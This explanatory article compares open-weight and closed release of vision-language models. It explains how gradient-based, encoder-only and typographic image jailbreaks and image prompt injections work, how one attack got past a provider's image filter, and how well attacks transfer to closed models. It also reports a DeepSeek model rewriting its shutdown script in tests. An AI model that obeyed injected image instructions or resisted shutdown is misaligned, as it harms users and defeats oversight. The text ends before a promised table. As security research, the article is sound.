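# Open-weight and restricted-access release of multimodal models: what each means for image jailbreaks and prompt injections

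## What do open-weight and restricted-access release mean for a model that reads images?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to read receipts, describe photographs and check drawings, and increasingly to operate a computer from images of its screen. Some developers release open-weight VLMs, which means anyone can download the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Other developers release restricted-access, or closed, VLMs. They keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model.

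The choice of release matters for security because an image can get a VLM to answer a question it was trained to refuse, or can carry instructions that make it act against its user. Who holds the weights partly determines who finds such images, whether they work on other models, and who can fix the flaw.

### From picture to answer

Most VLMs have three parts, which *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists as a vision encoder, a projector (often called a connector) and a large language model. When a user uploads a photograph of an open fridge and asks what to cook, the encoder has to turn the photograph into lists of numbers, because the language model works only on those. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) presents LLaVA, an early open VLM, as a minimal template for this design. LLaVA's encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match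 pictures with captions and then published. LLaVA's version of CLIP cuts the picture into squares 14 pixels wide, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives 256 squares. The encoder outputs one list of numbers, called a visual token, for each square.

Those lists have the wrong length and format for the language model. The connector converts them into the same kind of list that the language model uses for words, as *Do VLMs Need Vision Transformers?* (2026) describes. The language model then takes in the converted image of the fridge and the typed question as a single sequence, and it writes its answer piece by piece. Only training teaches the model to treat the image as something to look at and the question as something to act on.

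The image-reading parts are very small next to the rest. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) reports joining an encoder with 400 million parameters (weights) to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion, by training only a 50-million-parameter connector. For most current VLMs, developers train the encoder and language model further together, but the proportions are similar. The encoder in *Kimi K3*, an open-weight VLM from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 401 million of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, or about one in 7,000, according to its model card. An encoder of that size runs on a laptop. Developers often start from a published encoder instead of training their own, so VLMs from unrelated companies can have closely related encoders.

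### What holding the weights allows

A report on open models by the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights roughly as the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output for a given input. Someone with API access can send inputs and read outputs, while someone with the weights can also look at every number the model computes in between, for instance to see whether a harmless picture and a harmful one produce similar visual tokens.

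More important for attacks, the weights make it possible to compute gradients. A gradient gives, for each value in the picture, how much a slight change in that value would raise or lower the probability of a chosen answer. Every step from pixel to answer is arithmetic, so someone with the weights can work backwards from the answer to all the pixels in a single pass. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values (three per pixel). Someone without the weights could change these one at a time and watch the output, but that would take more than 150,000 requests for a single small improvement, and would work only if the provider reported probabilities. Cleverer estimation methods need fewer requests, but the gap is still large, which is why some attacks depend on having the weights of some model, though not necessarily the target's.

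Anyone who holds a model's weights can also use it unsupervised. No provider can suspend their account or notice 10,000 odd pictures in a row, and only their hardware limits the number of attempts. They can alter the model too, including by training away its refusals. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, points out that there is no way to recall all the copies already made. A model with a known flaw therefore stays in circulation. This partly helps researchers, since the exact model that failed one test remains available for the next.

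All of this requires a machine that can run the model. Kimi K3's weights, stored at about four bits each, take up some 1.4 terabytes, and computing gradients takes further memory. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) describes a smaller model, with 35 billion parameters in its language part, that runs in popular programs for personal computers.

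### The range of release

Model releases range from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report* calls a release open source only if it includes the training data and code and puts minimal limits on use. Most downloadable models come without that data and code, though people often call them open source anyway. The table simplifies the report's scale, adds vetted access, and shows whether an outsider can compute gradients in each case.

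| Form of release | What outsiders get | Gradients? |
|---|---|---|
| Full open source | Weights, training data and code, free to use and change | Yes |
| Open weights | Weights, sometimes under a restrictive licence | Yes |
| API with fine-tuning | Answers, plus the option of further training on the provider's servers | No |
| Plain API or app | Answers only | No |
| Vetted access | Whatever the developer grants to chosen people | Only if the grant includes weights |

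The top two rows hardly differ for an attack on a finished model. Training data and code help to explain a flaw, but an attacker needs only the weights to compute gradients. A licence can forbid an attack but does not technically prevent it.

Vetted access determines who can use a model, and a developer can combine it with the release option in any other row or use it as a stage before that option. Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, used it as a stage in releasing GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened access through the API, and finally it released the weights publicly. This is the company's own account, since Z.AI staff wrote the framework with Tse and colleagues at the safety organisation Concordia AI.

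As of late 2026, anyone can download capable models that read images. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B, whose weights came out in early December, accepts text, images and video, and its Apache 2.0 licence permits modification and commercial use. Kimi K3 also reads images, and Google's Gemma family has done so since Gemma 3 in 2025. In the GLM family, GLM-4.6V accepts images but the much larger GLM-5.2 does not. Among closed models, OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini all accept images.

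Estimates of how far open models trail vary by source. Moonshot AI reports that Kimi K3 scored 81.6 without tools on MMMU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions about images, against 81.2 for Claude Fable 5 and 83.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In November 2026, Roboflow, a company that sells computer-vision tools, tested 73 models on its own set of practical image tasks. Kimi K3 scored 56.0% and ranked 53rd, while Gemini 4 Neon led with 91.0%.

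### The model and the system around it

When someone uses Claude or Gemini through an app, the provider can filter what goes into and comes out of the model, keep records of use, and close accounts. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the provider's options as updating filters, revoking access, monitoring usage and, as a last resort, shutting the system down. These controls are not part of the weights, so someone who downloads a model does not get them. A joint paper for businesses by Microsoft and NVIDIA, summarised in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, says that a company running an open-weight model itself may have to supply the filters and monitoring too.

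An open-weight model comes without the provider's filters, but developers train most open models to refuse some requests, and this training is stored in the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a professor of cybersecurity at New York University, as saying that with an open-weight model "those safeguards are gone", which is right about the filters but too strong about the refusal training. That training protects against people who use the model unmodified, but much less against people who try to remove it.

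The same model can therefore be safer in one deployment than in another. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that, in a Concordia AI test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. These figures are second-hand and do not concern images, but the gap gives some idea of how much safeguards outside the model can change a system's behaviour. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek has since changed its release policy to assess downloads and hosted services separately, and to leave out service-level safeguards when testing any model it may publish.

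A comparison between an open model and a closed model may be comparing a model on its own with a system that has added safeguards. Kimi K3 is available both as a download and through Moonshot's API, and a result from one may not hold for the other.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Two kinds of attack use images, and they have different victims. Suppose a VLM refuses to tell a man how to break into houses, so he draws the request as a flowchart with the details left blank, uploads it and asks the model to fill it in. If the model complies, the drawing is an image jailbreak, which is an image that, alone or with text, gets a model to give its user an answer it was trained to refuse. The harm falls on the people he burgles, not on him. Such flowcharts are one of five attack methods that *PHANTOM* (Gallivanone, Khodadadi and colleagues, 2026) used to assemble 47,524 ready-made attacks on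 VLMs.

Suppose a traveller asks an assistant with access to her email to compare some hotels. One hotel's web page contains a picture with instructions in pale lettering to forward her messages to a stranger. If the assistant obeys, this is an image-based prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions that a third party placed in an image, against the user's wishes. The user is the victim here, and she may never find out, though she did nothing unusual.

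The type of release affects image jailbreaks and prompt injections differently. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can train the model not to refuse and has little need of an image jailbreak. Image jailbreaks therefore matter most where somebody else runs the model, which includes every closed model and any open one that the attacker reaches through a hosted service. Prompt injectors can't retrain the model they are attacking, because they never control the victim's copy. If the victim's assistant runs on public weights, though, they can test their attacks on an identical model first. Closing accounts, one of a provider's main defences against jailbreakers, does little against prompt injection because the account belongs to the victim.

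### Levels of access and the success rate

Researchers classify attacks by what the attacker can access. A white-box attacker has the target's own weights, while a black-box attacker can use only its inputs and outputs. A grey-box attacker falls between the two, with the weights of a related model, such as the one the target was made from. Grey-box access can arise when a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private, an arrangement that the NTIA describes as open at one stage of development and closed at another.

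An attacker without the target's weights can build the attack on an accessible model, called a surrogate, and then try it on the target. If it works on the target, it has transferred. Gallivanone and colleagues did this, producing their attacks against open models from the Qwen, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek families and then trying them on closed Claude, GPT and Gemini models. They call the tests on open models white-box. The label describes the attacker's access, but an attack may not use all of it. Drawing a flowchart, for example, doesn't require gradients.

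The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts judged successful. In the notation of *PHANTOM*, a judge *J* looks at a response *r* and the harmful goal *b* and gives a 1 for success or a 0 for failure. Over *N* attempts,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(r_i, b_i)$$

The judge is often another AI model, as it was in this case, and the results depend heavily on which judge is used. Gallivanone and colleagues chose a recent classifier because newer models often give evasive or only partly harmful answers, which only a lenient judge would count as successes.

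An attack's reported success rate also depends on how many tries the study allows per request. Suppose an attack works 5% of the time and each try is independent of the others. A study that counts single tries would report 5%, while one that counts requests broken within 50 tries would report 92%. If a provider closes the attacker's account after ten tries, the chance of at least one success is 40%.

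## How do images make a model misbehave, and which attacks need the weights?

Some attackers write or draw their request in a picture, which anyone who can upload a file can do. Others change a picture's pixel values until the numbers the language model receives push it towards a chosen answer. The resulting picture may look like coloured noise or an ordinary photograph, and the attacker usually needs the weights of some model to make it.

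### Working back from the answer

A gradient-based attack begins with the answer that the attacker wants, such as a reply that opens by agreeing to help. Given an image *x* and a typed prompt *t*, the model assigns that answer *y* a probability. The attacker looks for the image that makes the negative logarithm of this probability as small as possible:

$$L(x) = -\log p(y \mid x, t)$$

Researchers call this quantity the loss. If a model shown an ordinary photograph has a 0.001 probability of agreeing, the loss is 6.9, using natural logarithms. Changing the photograph so that the probability rises to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.1.

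Lowering the loss is equivalent to raising the probability of the answer, but the loss is easier to compute with. A model writes its answer in pieces, so the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its pieces. The loss uses the logarithm, which turns that product into a sum. Long answers are hard to target because their probability can be low even when each piece is likely. With 20 pieces at 0.9 each, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.12 and a loss of 2.1. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) found that a model that has begun a harmful answer goes on with it, so attackers can often target the opening alone.

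The attacker uses the gradient to move every pixel value slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then recomputes the gradient for the new picture and repeats. Many studies cap the change so that the picture still looks harmless. Under a cap of 16/255, for instance, a colour value of 100 can become anything from 84 to 116.

Pixels suit this method because their values can change by tiny amounts, and the effects add up. The loss in the example fell by 6.8, an average of about 0.000045 for each of the 150,528 values in a small picture. Words don't allow such small steps. No word lies halfway between "cat" and "cash", and the gradient is a poor guide to the effect of swapping a whole word, so the attacker has to test many candidates. The attacker also has far more pictures than texts to choose from. Qi, Henderson and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned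 Large Language Models*, calculated that a picture filling 32 places in the input of MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM, can take about 10^362,507 forms, while text filling the same places from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take at most 10^128.

### What the 2023 studies found

Qi and colleagues computed a picture that made MiniGPT-4 likely to produce 66 derogatory sentences. They paired the picture with 40 harmful requests, sampled ten answers to each, and judged the answers by hand. For comparison, they ran a text attack with the same loss and 66 sentences. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers when the attacks could change the picture or the text without limit.

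| Type of request | Harmless picture | Computed picture | Computed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on social groups | 26.2 | 78.5 | 58.5 |
| Disinformation | 48.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| Violence and crime | 50.1 | 84.0 | 24.0 |
| Malice towards humanity | 20.0 | 63.3 | 26.7 |

The picture also worked for disinformation and violence, which the 66 sentences did not cover. An attacker could therefore compute one picture and reuse it or give it to others. The text attack took about 12 times as much computing and did worse in every category. On violence and crime, it left the model less compliant than a harmless picture did.

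MiniGPT-4 was an easy target, since it complied with half of the requests about violence and crime without any attack. But Qi and colleagues also attacked a version of LLaVA that used Llama 2 Chat, a language model with much more safety training. On a separate test that prompts models to continue provocative texts, the attack raised this LLaVA model's share of toxic outputs from 9% to 52%.

Carlini and colleagues reported 100% success with images on LLaVA, LLaMA-Adapter and two versions of MiniGPT-4, though by a lower standard, since they counted any output that contained a chosen toxic phrase. The better of their two text attacks got Vicuna, the language model inside MiniGPT-4, to produce the phrase at most 8% of the time. To find out whether Vicuna was robust or the attack was weak, they used brute force on an older model, GPT-2, to assemble test cases that certainly had a solution. The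 attack solved 11% of them, or 31% when it could use ten times as much text. Its failure on Vicuna was therefore poor evidence of safety, and they conjectured that stronger text attacks would succeed.

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) computed pictures to control a version of LLaVA built on Llama 2 Chat. With changes to each pixel capped at 16/255, the model printed the attacker's chosen sentence exactly in 99% of tests, wrote a command to email the user's text to the attacker in 90%, and complied with harmful requests in 92%. With the original picture, the rates were 0%, 0% and 4%. Making the model answer consistently as if the Eiffel Tower were in Rome was harder, with 10% success under the same cap and 85% with no cap. The test questions weren't used to compute the pictures, so an attacker doesn't have to know what the victim will ask.

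The conjecture about text attacks soon gained support when Bailey and colleagues tried a newer one, GCG, which jailbroke LLaVA in 82% of tests. GCG was much worse at precise control. It produced the exact sentence in 13.5% of tests and the email command in none. Images kept a clear advantage when the attacker needed exact wording, which commands to computer programs often require.

Later work with more models confirmed that attackers who have a model's weights can reliably break it. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, minimised the same kind of loss in a study of more than 40 open VLMs. They always broke the model they attacked, and did so about as quickly whether or not its language model had received safety training. The images barely worked on other models. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language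 Model Jailbreaking* (2026) likewise describes gradient-based attacks as usually model-specific and impossible to run directly on closed models.

Withholding the weights therefore prevents an attack that otherwise almost always works, and the remaining danger from computed images depends largely on whether images computed on other models transfer to the withheld one. A company that hosts an open model doesn't get this protection, because an attacker can compute an image on a downloaded copy and upload it to the company's service. The image should work there too, unless a filter blocks it or the service alters the file enough to spoil the attack.

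### Attacks that need only the vision encoder

If two very different pictures produce the same output from the vision encoder, the language model cannot distinguish between them. Anyone who has a copy of the encoder can search for such a pair.

Shayegani, Dong and Abu-Ghazaleh (2023), in *Jailbreak in pieces*, did this with CLIP. They chose a target picture of something the model should not help with, such as a weapon, and altered a harmless-looking picture until the encoder gave nearly the same output for both. If *E* stands for the encoder, they minimised the distance

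$$L(x) = \lVert E(x) - E(x_{\text{target}}) \rVert$$

This formula doesn't include the language model or its answer. The attacker types a vague question about what the picture shows, and the language model gets the dangerous part of the request from the encoder. Computing a picture typically took 10 to 15 minutes on a modest rented graphics processor.

Shayegani and colleagues tried eight categories of forbidden content, and three people judged the answers without seeing the inputs. The attack succeeded in 87% of attempts on LLaVA and 63% on LLaMA-Adapter V2 when the target picture combined objects with written words. It succeeded in under 1% when the target was CLIP's encoding of a typed description. CLIP encodes pictures and texts in separate regions of its output space, and the researchers suspect that a picture pushed towards the text region no longer resembles anything the rest of the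 model can interpret. They caution that the lower rate on LLaMA-Adapter V2 is not a sign of safety, since that model was worse at understanding images.

The connector offers little protection. *VEAttack* (Mei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a connector that is a single matrix *W*, as in the first LLaVA. If the attacker changes the encoder's output by at least Δ, the connector's output changes by at least σΔ, where σ is the smallest singular value of *W*, the smallest factor by which it stretches any input. The proof assumes that σ is above zero. For example, if σ is 0.5, a change of 10 in the encoder's output changes the connector's output by at least 5. In the paper's experiments, image changes of at most 4/255, computed on CLIP alone, cut a standard captioning score by 94.5%.

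That proof guarantees only that some change gets through, and it is much easier to make a caption wrong than to make the model give a caption the attacker chose. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, measured both on four newer open models, whose encoders made up between 1.6% and 18% of their parameters. The altered pictures made the model's description wrong in at least 93% of attempts. They made the model describe a particular other picture in about 2% to 47% of attempts, depending on the model and the size of the change. The researchers paired the pictures at random, so an attack might have to make the model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Neither study tested jailbreaks, but the 2% to 47% range is more relevant to jailbreaks and prompt injections because both require the attacker to steer the model.

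An encoder-only attack remains possible when the language model's weights are withheld. Suppose a company connects an unmodified copy of CLIP to a secret language model and sells access to the combined model. An attacker can download CLIP, use it to compute an adversarial image without the language model's weights, and upload the image.

The attacker must know which encoder the company uses, and companies may not disclose it. OpenAI had not disclosed how GPT-4 processes images when Carlini and colleagues wrote their paper. A company may also have trained the encoder further, as most developers now do, in which case the published version's output only approximates that of the encoder in use. Shayegani and colleagues measured their success rates on open models. Their warning about closed models that contain public encoders is a plausible inference, but they did not test it.

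### Requests written into the picture

In a typographic attack, the attacker puts the request in the picture as readable words or a diagram and keeps the typed message harmless. *FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) put the forbidden request in the picture and used a neutral typed message to ask the model to complete what the picture showed. This kind of attack needs neither gradients nor an encoder, so an ordinary account that accepts images is enough.

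Gong and colleagues tried 500 harmful questions on six open models. The attack succeeded for 82.5% of the questions on average, compared with 44.8% when they typed the questions as plain text. They counted a question as a success if any of five tries worked, and judged the answers by hand. On a subset of 50 questions, the success rates were 18 to 20 percentage points lower when an AI judged the answers.

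The averages somewhat exaggerate the picture's effect. CogVLM, one of the six models, gave harmful answers to only 8.2% of the typed questions, mostly because it handled questions without a picture poorly and replied with nonsense. Without CogVLM, the rise is still large, from 52% to 82%.

They argue that the language model's refusal training covered typed requests but not the visual tokens it receives when the same sentence appears in a picture, even though both give it roughly the same meaning. To check this, they compared the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless questions. In LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, the two kinds of question formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when shown as pictures. In CogVLM they overlapped even when typed, so the explanation fits two of the three models examined.

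On one version of MiniGPT-4, this simple typographic attack beat attacks that use the weights. Gong and colleagues took 150 questions that had never produced a harmful answer when typed. The typographic attack succeeded for 82% of those about illegal activity, 38% of those about hate speech and 86% of those about malware. Qi and colleagues' method succeeded for 30%, 6% and 10% respectively, and GCG for no more than 10% on any topic. The comparison is a little unfair to Qi and colleagues' computed picture, which they designed for general use, whereas a typographic picture contains the particular question. Even so, an attacker who has the weights may do better with a typographic attack that doesn't use them. Typographic methods remain in use, and two of them supplied about 45% of the ready-made attacks that Gallivanone and colleagues published in 2026.

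The attack also worked on closed models, though less often. Gong and colleagues report that it succeeded 34% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-4V (2023) and 48% on its GPT-4o (2024), compared with 18% and 28% for typed questions. They attribute the lower rates to a tool OpenAI used to check images for harmful text, and a variant they designed to get past the tool succeeded 70% and 62% of the time. The limited protection came from a filter around the model, which a company hosting an open model could also install. Keeping the weights secret didn't help, because the attack doesn't use them.

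### From a picture on a page to an agent's action

An agent is a model connected to software that carries out the model's chosen actions, such as clicking a button or sending an email. When the traveller's assistant opens the hotel page with the pale lettering, the software takes a screenshot, and the model receives the lettering along with her request. If the model treats the lettering as an instruction, it writes a command to forward her messages, and the software runs that command like any other.

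A prompt injection is harder than a typographic jailbreak in one respect, because the attacker's text in the image has to override the user's request. In a typographic jailbreak, as Gong and colleagues point out, the typed message and the image serve the same goal.

An attacker who puts readable text in an image only needs to get the image in front of the agent. Shayegani and colleagues found in 2023 that Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, both closed, treated text in uploaded images as instructions. When the researchers typed the same instruction into the chat, Bing often ended the conversation, so Microsoft had evidently guarded better against typed instructions than against those in images.

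A user who looks at the screen may notice an attack written in readable text. A computed picture can hide the instruction. Bailey and colleagues tested how this might work on a web page, where an attacker controls only part of what the agent sees. They changed only a square patch in a picture of about 224 by 224 pixels. With the patch in a fixed place, covering about a fifth of the picture, LLaVA wrote the command that leaked the user's text in 92% of tests. When the patch could appear anywhere, success fell to 36%, even though the patch covered about 80% of the picture. Real pages scroll and windows change size, so an attacker would rarely know where the patch would appear.

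An attacker with only the encoder has less control over an agent. Shayegani and colleagues hid content in images and then asked for ordinary help, such as a cover letter or a message about groceries. The hidden content appeared in the reply in 81% of attempts on LLaVA and 42% on LLaMA-Adapter V2. Hidden instructions, unlike hidden subject matter, rarely worked. With this method, an attacker could more easily insert an advertisement or a falsehood into someone's email than make an agent send an email.

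Both groups attacked chat models from 2023 and checked what the models wrote. The assistant with email access that Bailey and colleagues describe is hypothetical. Their success rates show that an image can make a model write a working command, but are weak evidence of how often such an attack would work on current agents.

### Attacks by the access they need

The last column of the table covers only the secrecy of the weights. A provider's filters and monitoring can hinder any of these attacks, regardless of who has the weights.

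| Attack | What the attacker needs | What closing the weights does |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based jailbreak | The target's weights | Removes the direct attack, but a picture built on a surrogate may transfer |
| Encoder-only attack | The weights of the target's vision encoder | Hinders it, but hardly at all if the encoder is public, known and unchanged |
| Typographic jailbreak | An account that accepts images | Leaves it |
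| Prompt injection in readable text | A way to put a picture in front of the agent | Leaves it |
| Prompt injection hidden with gradients | The target's weights and a way to put a picture in front of the agent | Removes the direct attack, but a picture built on a surrogate may transfer |

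## Do image attacks built on open models work on closed ones?

An attacker who cannot get a closed model's weights can compute an image on an open model and try it on the closed one. Researchers report very different results. Some could hardly ever get a jailbreak image to work on a second model, even a similar one, while others fooled leading closed models about four times in five. Both results can be true because the researchers were trying to make the models do different things.

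### Jailbreak images that worked on only one model

Schaeffer and colleagues studied what makes a jailbreak image transfer between models. Most of their models came from Prismatic, a research family that combines a few encoders and language models in dozens of ways. This let them compare vision-language models that differed in a single part. They computed an image on one of 30 models and showed it to other models along with harmful requests. Claude 3 Opus scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

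The images had little or no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model as the attacked model. Neither safety training nor the attack's starting image changed this.

Attackers often optimize one image against several models at once, hoping it will also fool a model outside the group. Schaeffer and colleagues did this with groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group but none outside it.

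Breaking eight models took about as many steps as breaking one. This may be because there are so many more possible pictures than texts that an attacker's program can find one that exploits a separate quirk in each model, without finding a weakness they share. Schaeffer and colleagues offer this as a conjecture about why the images didn't transfer. They don't claim that transferable images are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks.

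All their targets were open models. A closed model usually has less in common with an attacker's surrogate than two Prismatic models have with each other, so these images would probably do no better on closed models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that Rando and colleagues independently found in 2024 that image jailbreaks also did not transfer between Chameleon models, which, unlike Prismatic models, handle pictures and words in one shared format from the start.

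### Why two similar models can have different weaknesses

Gupta and colleagues start from the fact that two networks can give the same output for every input while storing information differently internally. For example, two tiny networks might each store two numbers about a picture. One stores (3, 1) and outputs the first number, while the other stores (1, 3) and outputs the second. Both output 3, and their outputs match for every other picture too.

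If an attacker alters the picture so that the 3 becomes a 5, both networks output 5. If the attacker instead adds 2 to the first number stored inside each network, the network that stored (3, 1) outputs 5, but the other now stores (3, 3) and still outputs 3.

The general case works the same way. Let φ(*x*) be the list of *H* numbers that a network computes from an input *x*, which researchers call its representation. Let *w* be the weights that turn the list into an output:

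$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network stores Q⁻¹φ(*x*) instead and uses the weights Qᵀ*w*, where *Q* is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so its output is the same:

$$(Q^{T}w) \cdot (Q^{-1}\phi(x)) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

This holds for every input, including one that an attacker has altered, so attacks on the input transfer perfectly. If the attacker instead adds a list of numbers δ to the representation, the output of the original network changes by *w* · δ and that of the second by *w* · (*Q*δ), which is usually a different number.

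An attacker who can add only a δ of limited length does the most damage to the original network by pointing δ in the same direction as *w*. If *Q* is a rotation, the effect on the second network, as a fraction of the effect on the original, is

$$R = \frac{w \cdot (Qw)}{\lVert w \rVert^{2}} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between *w* and *Qw*. If *Q* is a random rotation, *R* is negative as often as it is positive, so its average is zero. Half the time, the attack pushes the second network away from what the attacker wants. The average size of *R*, ignoring its sign, is about

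$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

Many language models with around 7 billion parameters use lists of 4,096 numbers. For *H* = 4,096, the formula gives √(2/12,868), or about 1.2%. An attack that moves the original network's output by 10 would typically move the second network's output by about 0.12, in either direction. Under Gupta and colleagues' bound, the attack has less than a three-in-a-billion chance of having at least a tenth of its original effect on the second network.

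They argue that a computed picture affects a VLM's language model in much the same way as the added δ. Language models all learn from text and take it as input, but a picture reaches the language model through a connector, and each VLM's connector converts it differently. That would explain why sharing an encoder or a language model didn't help Schaeffer and colleagues' images work on other VLMs.

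The explanation depends on the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, because the derivation does not prove it. A picture is an ordinary input to the VLM as a whole, so the same algebra implies that two VLMs that gave identical answers to every picture would share every picture attack. Gupta and colleagues also acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a random rotation.

One experiment compared the numbers that the connectors of several VLMs produced from the same 100 ordinary pictures. No two VLMs produced similar numbers. Attacks computed directly on those numbers, bypassing the encoder and connector, did transfer between models. Nobody can upload such numbers to a closed service, but the result suggests that the connector is the main obstacle to transfer.

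They also computed text attacks with GCG on pairs of Prismatic VLMs and tried them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100%, with some sign that it was higher when the models shared a language model. The Prismatic models' resistance to transferred attacks is therefore specific to computed images.

Small changes to a model can also stop an attack image from working. In *FORCE*, Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) attacked LLaVA-1.5 and then altered its weights. A change of 0.0002, far smaller than the difference between two separately trained models, could be enough to make a successful image fail.

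### Improved jailbreak images

If attackers have too many pictures to choose from, restricting the choice should help their attacks work on other models. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, did this with UltraBreak, a method that searches for a picture that still works after small shifts, rotations and changes in size. The method also accepts any answer with roughly the right meaning.

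They computed one picture using Qwen2-VL, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and tried it on five other open models. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average success rate rose from 6% with no attack to 52%. When they removed the restrictions on the picture, the success rate on four of these models fell from 58% to 30%. This supports Schaeffer and colleagues' conjecture and means Schaeffer and colleagues' failure was partly due to their method.

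UltraBreak's computed picture still had only a small advantage over a typographic attack. On the requests that Gong and colleagues compiled for *FigStep*, UltraBreak succeeded 71% of the time on the five models, and FigStep succeeded 67% of the time. UltraBreak's main benefit is that the same picture can be used for every request.

Cui and colleagues also tried the picture on closed models. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model answered harmfully.

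| Closed model | No attack | UltraBreak |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 26 | 39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 28 | 42 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 6 | 16 |
| GPT-5 | 24 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 | 20 |

GPT-4.1 nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku are small, cheap models. The attack raised the average success rate on them from 20.0% to 32.3%, or about 12 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 50 requests per model, in which case each model answered five to seven more requests with the attack than without it. That is too few to be sure of the effect on any one model, but the success rate rose on all three.

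The gain is weak evidence of how well the attack would work on the most dangerous requests, because Cui and colleagues left those out of this test, partly to avoid having the providers block them. The use of milder requests may also explain why the models answered a fifth of them without any attack.

UltraBreak pairs the picture with a typed instruction about how the model should begin its answer. When Cui and colleagues used the instruction alone on four open models, success on AdvBench rose from about 6% to 25%. Adding the picture raised it to 58%. They didn't run this check on closed models, so the instruction may account for some of the 12-point gain there.

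The attack had almost no effect on the larger closed models. GPT-5 answered about one more request in 50, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered fewer than it did without the attack. Odd pictures may make some closed models refuse more often. Qi and colleagues' method, which Cui and colleagues ran for comparison, lowered the average share of requests answered by the three small models from 20% to 11%.

Cui and colleagues think model size explains the difference. In their tests on open Qwen models, transfer generally improved when the surrogate was larger and worsened when the target was larger. If this pattern continues at larger sizes, each larger open VLM gives attackers a better surrogate. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the model they used, but they lacked the computing power to test whether the pattern continues. GPT-5 and Claude also have safeguards that the Qwen models lack,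 so size may be only part of the reason.

Lin and colleagues got similar results with a different method, FORCE, which keeps the image from relying on fine details that matter only to the surrogate. They computed up to 100 images per request on LLaVA-1.5 and counted a request as a success if any image worked. Depending on the set of requests, they succeeded on 1% to 3% of requests with GPT-5, 1% to 5% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 6% to 19% with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On three open models built much like LLaVA, they succeeded on 28% to 92%.

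Those low rates came from a test that favored the attacker, since few real attackers could send a provider 100 strange pictures per request without risking their account. But LLaVA-1.5 is a small model from 2023, and attacks built on a better surrogate might succeed more often. Lin and colleagues mainly compared FORCE with a standard gradient-based attack, which already reached 4% to 16% on Gemini. Gemini might have answered some of those requests even with a harmless picture.

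Newer work indicates that jailbreak images can transfer to models they were not built on. *Overloading Large Vision-Language Models for Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that overwhelms a model with complex patterns. It succeeded against the open model InternVL3.5 in 80% to 82% of attempts when built on other open models, compared with 84% when built on InternVL3.5 itself. *Jailbreak Connectivity* (October 2026) reports that images built on an arbitrarily chosen open model got past the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method builds each image using a rough estimate of what models in general refuse. This is evidence that such images exist for a recent closed model, but not that they are common or easy to find.

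### Making closed models misdescribe a picture

Computed images transfer much better when the attacker only wants the model to describe something that isn't there. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered a picture without changing any colour value by more than 16 out of 255. Six leading models then described a market scene, although a person would still see the original.

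Their method, O-Attack, is an encoder-only attack that matches the altered picture to a chosen target picture at several late stages of open CLIP encoders. It follows M-Attack, which Li, Zhao and colleagues presented in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025). M-Attack matches random sections of the picture to the target using only the encoders' final output. Both attacks used the same three published encoders.

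To measure success, Nie and colleagues had the model under attack caption the altered picture and the target picture. Another AI model rated the captions' similarity from 0 to 1, and anything above 0.5 counted as a success. The table gives success rates in percent for both methods, tested under the same rules.

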